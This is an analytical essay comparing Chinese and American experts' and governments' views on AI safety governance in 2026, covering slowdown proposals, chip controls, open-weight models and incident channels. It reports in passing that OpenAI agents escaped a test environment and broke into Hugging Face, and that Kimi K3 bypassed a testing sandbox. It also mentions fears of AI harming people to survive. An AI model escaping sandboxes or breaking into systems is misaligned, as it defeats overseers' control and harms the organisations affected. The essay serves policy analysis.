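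Experts in both China and the United States have worried about AI escaping human control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. Zhang Ya-Qin compared AI with uranium and radium, which he said people might have been better off not discovering. In 2020 Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University described AI systems that would harm people to survive. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that highly autonomous systems could make catastrophic mistakes. Four US senators warned that advanced AI might help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons.

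One difference Wasil and Durgin noted is that Chinese standards for generative AI list content that threatens the socialist system among the main security risks. But a state committee issued these standards, and none of the Chinese scientists in the study raised the subject, so this is a difference between governments.

The study can't show how common concern about extreme AI risks is, because Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged those risks. Researchers in China or the United States who found the idea absurd could not have appeared in it. Wasil and Durgin also set aside the debate over how likely the risks are, and they say their method was subjective and not comprehensive.

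The mix of speakers is also uneven, as a count of the quotations they print shows.

| Subject | Chinese side | American side |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Four from scientists, three from a state standards committee | One from a scientist, one from a company head, three from members of Congress |
| International cooperation | Four from the Chinese government, one from a scientist | One from a Senate committee, one from a government institute |

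The study's only scientist on the American side is Bengio, who works in Montreal. Its only scientist on cooperation is Zhang Bo, who wanted people from many countries and fields to take part in governing AI. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that some leading people on both sides share certain fears, but weak evidence about which institutions scientists in either country want. Its best material on institutions comes from texts that both sides signed, such as the IDAIS statements.

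Brian Tse of Concordia AI reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes him as saying that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. Tse works mostly with people who already take the risks seriously, so his conclusion may not hold for the field as a whole.

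Differences in framing can hide similarities. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. A foreign analyst who searched Chinese papers for a literal translation of "recursive self-improvement" could miss much of this work. Keyword searches like Wasil and Durgin's have the same weakness.

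Chinese and Western scientists agreed most closely at the Capitol Hill meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired on 30 April 2026. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke there with Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. According to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), published by Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, all four argued that losing control of advanced AI is plausible and that current assessments may underestimate the danger. They also drew a parallel with Cold War nuclear arms control.

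### The UN or a smaller group of states

Unlike the American government, the Chinese government wants the UN to lead on AI governance. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Some American politicians had earlier been more open to common standards, but with chosen partners. Wasil and Durgin quote a summary of a 2024 Senate bill that would have sought alliances with "like-minded countries", a group unlikely to include China.

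In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules and norms. Pause AI, a campaign group, instead wants an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* explains. Although both groups are Western, Pause AI's position is closer to that of Chinese scientists who support a treaty than to Anthropic's.

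Chinese scientists don't all follow their government on this point. Zeng has asked for a central UN role, but he also signed the Beijing and Venice statements, which don't mention the UN. On Capitol Hill, Xue proposed "safe zones" for the United States and China, where researchers could work together on safety technology, mutual recognition of standards and shared monitoring of risks. If governments adopted these proposals, the joint research would be on step 2 of the scale, the monitoring on step 3 and the recognition of standards on step 4.

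Two countries can agree faster than the UN's 193 members, and the United States and China have the most advanced developers. But a bilateral agreement would leave other countries exposed to risks they had no say over. Xue's proposal doesn't rule out a wider UN agreement later, so a scientist could support both.

### Safety alone, or safety with development

The Chinese government considers the right of poorer countries to use and develop AI to be part of AI governance. Xue shares this concern, and at the meeting where he discussed existential risk, he also called for joint efforts to support developing countries and narrow the "AI divide". I-AIIG attributes that call to him and not to Tegmark or Krueger.

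American texts more often treat safety separately from access to AI. None of the American quotations in Wasil and Durgin's study includes a call for wider access, whereas the Chinese government insists in its initiative that no country should be left behind. Anthropic restricts access for security reasons. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) said that since September 2025 it had refused its models to any company worldwide that is majority-owned by entities headquartered in China or other restricted regions.

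One treaty could still combine the two approaches. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. An AI agreement could similarly offer access to safe systems in return for accepting limits on dangerous ones. This bargain is more difficult with AI because the same general model may help both a hospital and a hacker, and those uses are harder to separate than nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

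### Open-weight models

Companies disagree more sharply about open-weight models than scientists do. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models secret, while DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers have built their following by publishing theirs. A DeepSeek engineer reportedly said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. The Chinese government's initiative also supports open-source AI.

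Supporters of open models can point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face then analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

Open-weight models also help attackers, because users can modify them and pass them on with little oversight. In August, one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese scientists who signed the London statement recognised this danger when they recommended safeguards for open-weight models. On this subject they are closer to their Western co-signatories than to many Chinese developers. But they did not ask for a general ban on open release, so they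 differ from anyone in the West who wants one.

### Chip exports

The governments disagree most directly about access to advanced chips. Developers need many of these chips to train and run the best models, and Astral Codex Ten puts the American advantage over China in computing power at about ten to one. Chhabra called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

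Western companies and officials disagree on how to use this advantage. Anthropic wants tight controls, while Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, favoured selling chips to China. According to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also supports sales, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish. Trump said in November that he wanted China to get only older chips, then added that he would accept selling it none.

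In the week of the November summit, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against new American restrictions, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chinese scientists have said much less in public about chips than about models, though the 16 societies that issued a joint text in April 2026 objected to "technological hegemony".

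The Venice signatories hoped that mechanisms built into chips might one day help states check each other's large training runs. That plan would work best if Chinese data centres used chips that both sides trusted, but export controls push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, whose mechanisms Washington would find harder to trust.

### Outside evaluators inside companies

Anthropic has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. But Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that AI companies could regulate themselves.

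Channel NewsAsia describes China's system as a mix of duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Xue said on Capitol Hill that the Chinese approach relies on cooperation between government and industry rather than adversarial oversight. China has not proposed embedded evaluators, who can watch a model during development. A regulator who tests finished products may act too late. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, began inside a company's own test environment.

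Chinese scientists have asked for more outside checking than their government has. Those who signed the Venice statement wanted independent experts to review safety cases, and envisaged verification between states in the long run. Evaluators embedded in AI companies wouldn't provide that verification by themselves. If Anthropic lets an American auditor into its offices, the Chinese government learns nothing unless it trusts the auditor or can see the results. The American government would have the same doubts about a domestic audit of a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai. Domestic evaluators therefore don't fit any of the six steps, but they could prepare for step 5 if each country accepted the other's reports.

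### The dispute over a slower pace

The disagreement about slowing development became public in September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 September Amodei published an essay warning that AI might soon outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He wanted companies to agree on safety standards and on rules for how quickly they release new systems, and he called for global cooperation. Altman agreed, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right".

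*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. He wanted action against distillation too, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its model Claude.

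A call to slow down came with chip controls because a pause by American developers alone would shrink their lead over China. For example, American developers with a nine-month lead who stopped work for three months would be only six months ahead if Chinese developers kept going. If both sides stopped, the lead would remain nine months. Chip controls slow Chinese developers without their consent, so American companies can pause and still stay ahead. Amodei told CBS News that the hardest dilemma for his proposal was that China and other adversaries might not slow down.

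In Beijing, the same plan can look like a way for American companies to decide how fast everyone develops AI. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" on 13 September and accused its supporters of trying to exclude China from AI governance. The next day, China Daily compared the agreement between Amodei, Altman and Musk to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The newspaper said the agreement was meant to hinder China's progress, win favourable policies in the United States, and keep investors enthusiastic.

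The official criticism was partly fair, since chip controls do help preserve an American lead and Chinese companies had no part in the agreement between the three executives. But a proposal can serve its author's interests and still address a real danger. The editorials attack motives without addressing whether AI is advancing faster than anyone can control it.

In the same editorial, which Tom's Hardware quoted at length in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily still urged China and the United States to work together where neither could manage the consequences alone. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was less specific, saying on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and calling for open and inclusive development.

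Yet Chinese authorities took some of the same dangers seriously. On the day Guo spoke, they published the third version of their safety framework, in which they warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that might exceed human control. In June, Premier Li Qiang had warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace with technology, as The Standard reported in *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). The government disagreed with Amodei mainly about who should act and on what terms.

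Chinese companies had commercial reasons to keep going. NDTV Profit, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that they released 16 models in a single month. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worried American developers, and suggested that its makers might need to speed up to "feel the risks". Thorbecke considers this the wrong answer, and points out that a paper by DeepSeek researchers, including the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the behaviour of AI agents as "untrustworthy".

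In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules on generative AI. This weakens the claim that China would never slow down. But it is little evidence about whether China would limit AI development itself, because the delay concerned public release and developers could keep training their models in the meantime.

### Disagreement in the West

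The American government also refused to slow down. Johnson said the United States couldn't impose a moratorium without losing its edge over China, Qi (2026) reported in the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Bessent wanted AI laboratories to answer for what they create but thought staying ahead of China was important. Trump dismissed critics of AI as "very negative forces", Chen (2026) reported in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

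Other Western writers question the race itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of a contest that America must win. After Trump's inauguration, for instance, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement urging the president to win the "AI War". Transformer argues that this story benefits the people who promote it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes a related criticism of Amodei, who warns that AI could produce drone armies and total surveillance but also cites the danger of China getting there first as a reason for his company to help the United States.

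Astral Codex Ten accepts that an American lead matters but doubts that safety rules threaten it. It estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would change the race by perhaps 1–2%. The estimate covers only rules short of a pause, so it can't show that America could stop training for half a year with little effect on its lead.

The Chinese experts whom the Global Times interviewed told Qi that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused both aimed to contain China. This description fits Johnson and parts of Amodei's essay, but not Pause AI, which wants the same limits on both countries. In Chen's article, experts urged cooperation because even the winner of the race would face shared risks. Neither article is a reliable guide to what AI scientists think, because the newspaper chooses whom to interview and the "experts" it quotes may be scholars of trade or foreign policy.

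### Chinese scientists on slowing down

The best evidence of Chinese scientists' own views comes from a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on 2 December 2026. Two days earlier, Amodei and Altman had published further essays about the pace of AI. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Amodei had postponed training Anthropic's next leading model by at least six weeks and proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own work at a "real competitive cost".

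Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, rejected a general slowdown. "Development is paramount," he said, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Kanchwala (2026) in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. In 2023 he had written in Party newspapers of a possible "extinction of humanity", so he can't easily be called a sceptic about the danger.

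Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. His model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. That model allows more caution than it first appears to, because regulators must approve a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers on it, and can ground any type that proves dangerous. Similar rules for AI would delay individual models without limiting research as a whole.

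Xue, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. If he is right, a targeted rule against systems that exceed their design could take effect only after the harm had begun. Regulators would then need a safety margin, such as a lower threshold or a slower pace. Xue himself doesn't seem to have concluded that a slower pace was needed. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he believed self-improvement had already begun in the industry, but put more weight on models' behaviour than on slowing development.

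The speakers' views resemble the government's preference for development with safeguards, and at least one of them, Gao, sits on a national advisory committee for AI. But Gao and Gong gave technical and practical reasons for their views, and Xue's warning was not a defence of Chinese policy. They also supported cooperation with the United States, which the Global Times had demanded while distrusting American motives.

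Three speakers can't represent all Chinese scientists. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had publicly supported a conditional ban on superintelligence a year earlier, and the reports from Hong Kong don't quote either of them. A person could hold both positions, for example by wanting ordinary models to advance quickly but opposing any system far beyond human ability. Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals could lead to a similar limit. The disagreement may therefore be more about whether to slow everything that might lead to the most dangerous systems than about whether to stop those systems.

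### What the governments agreed in 2026

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, both governments said they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. They also announced a dialogue on AI risks. In their London statement five months earlier, the scientists had asked governments for similar warnings about attacks, but nobody has shown that the statement influenced the negotiators.

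Trump played down the agreement. The day after the White House announced the channel, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would rather not combine AI efforts with China because America was far ahead. He also said that he and Xi hadn't spent much time discussing AI, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report.

A channel is only useful if each side answers it and knows when to use it. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a call on a military crisis line when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Gong wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. The July attack, in which one American company's agents broke into another company's systems, shows why such an agreement matters. Under a rule that covered only harm across borders, China might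 not have been told about the attack, even though Chinese developers could have learned from the failure. By early December, the status of the channel and the dialogue was still unclear.

According to the American account, the leaders went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both his remarks and a report from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which quotes Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's words are consistent with the military agreement Bessent described but don't confirm it.

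On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ noted that he gave no details of their content, timing or enforcement. He had opposed global regulation a day earlier. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since he could accept rules with China and reject rules from the UN. According to the Chinese record of the summit, the two sides promised greater cooperation on AI, which could mean anything from shared limits to academic exchanges.

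| Step | The two governments in 2026 | What Chinese scientists have asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared assessment | A dialogue on AI risks, with no announced joint report | A UN expert working group (Zeng) |
| 2. Joint research | No known agreement | "Safe zones" for American and Chinese researchers (Xue) |
| 3. Incident channels | A communication channel, not clearly in operation by December | Common definitions and mandatory reports (Gong) |
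| 4. Standards and red lines | Human involvement in military decisions, on Bessent's account; "joint guardrails" without published content | An international agreement on red lines (Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue and others) |
| 5. Verification | No known agreement | An international audit and, later, verification between states (signatories of the Beijing and Venice statements) |
| 6. Binding limits | No known agreement; Trump refuses to slow down | A conditional prohibition on superintelligence (Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin) |

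The clearest overlap is on step 3, where both governments have announced a channel and Chinese scientists have suggested how to make it work. The military commitment would reach step 4 if both sides confirmed it in writing, but it covers only the use of AI in war, while the Beijing red lines also prohibit certain civilian systems, including ones that improve themselves without human approval. "Joint guardrails" could mean something similar or much less, so the term can't be placed on the scale until the two governments say what they intend to forbid.
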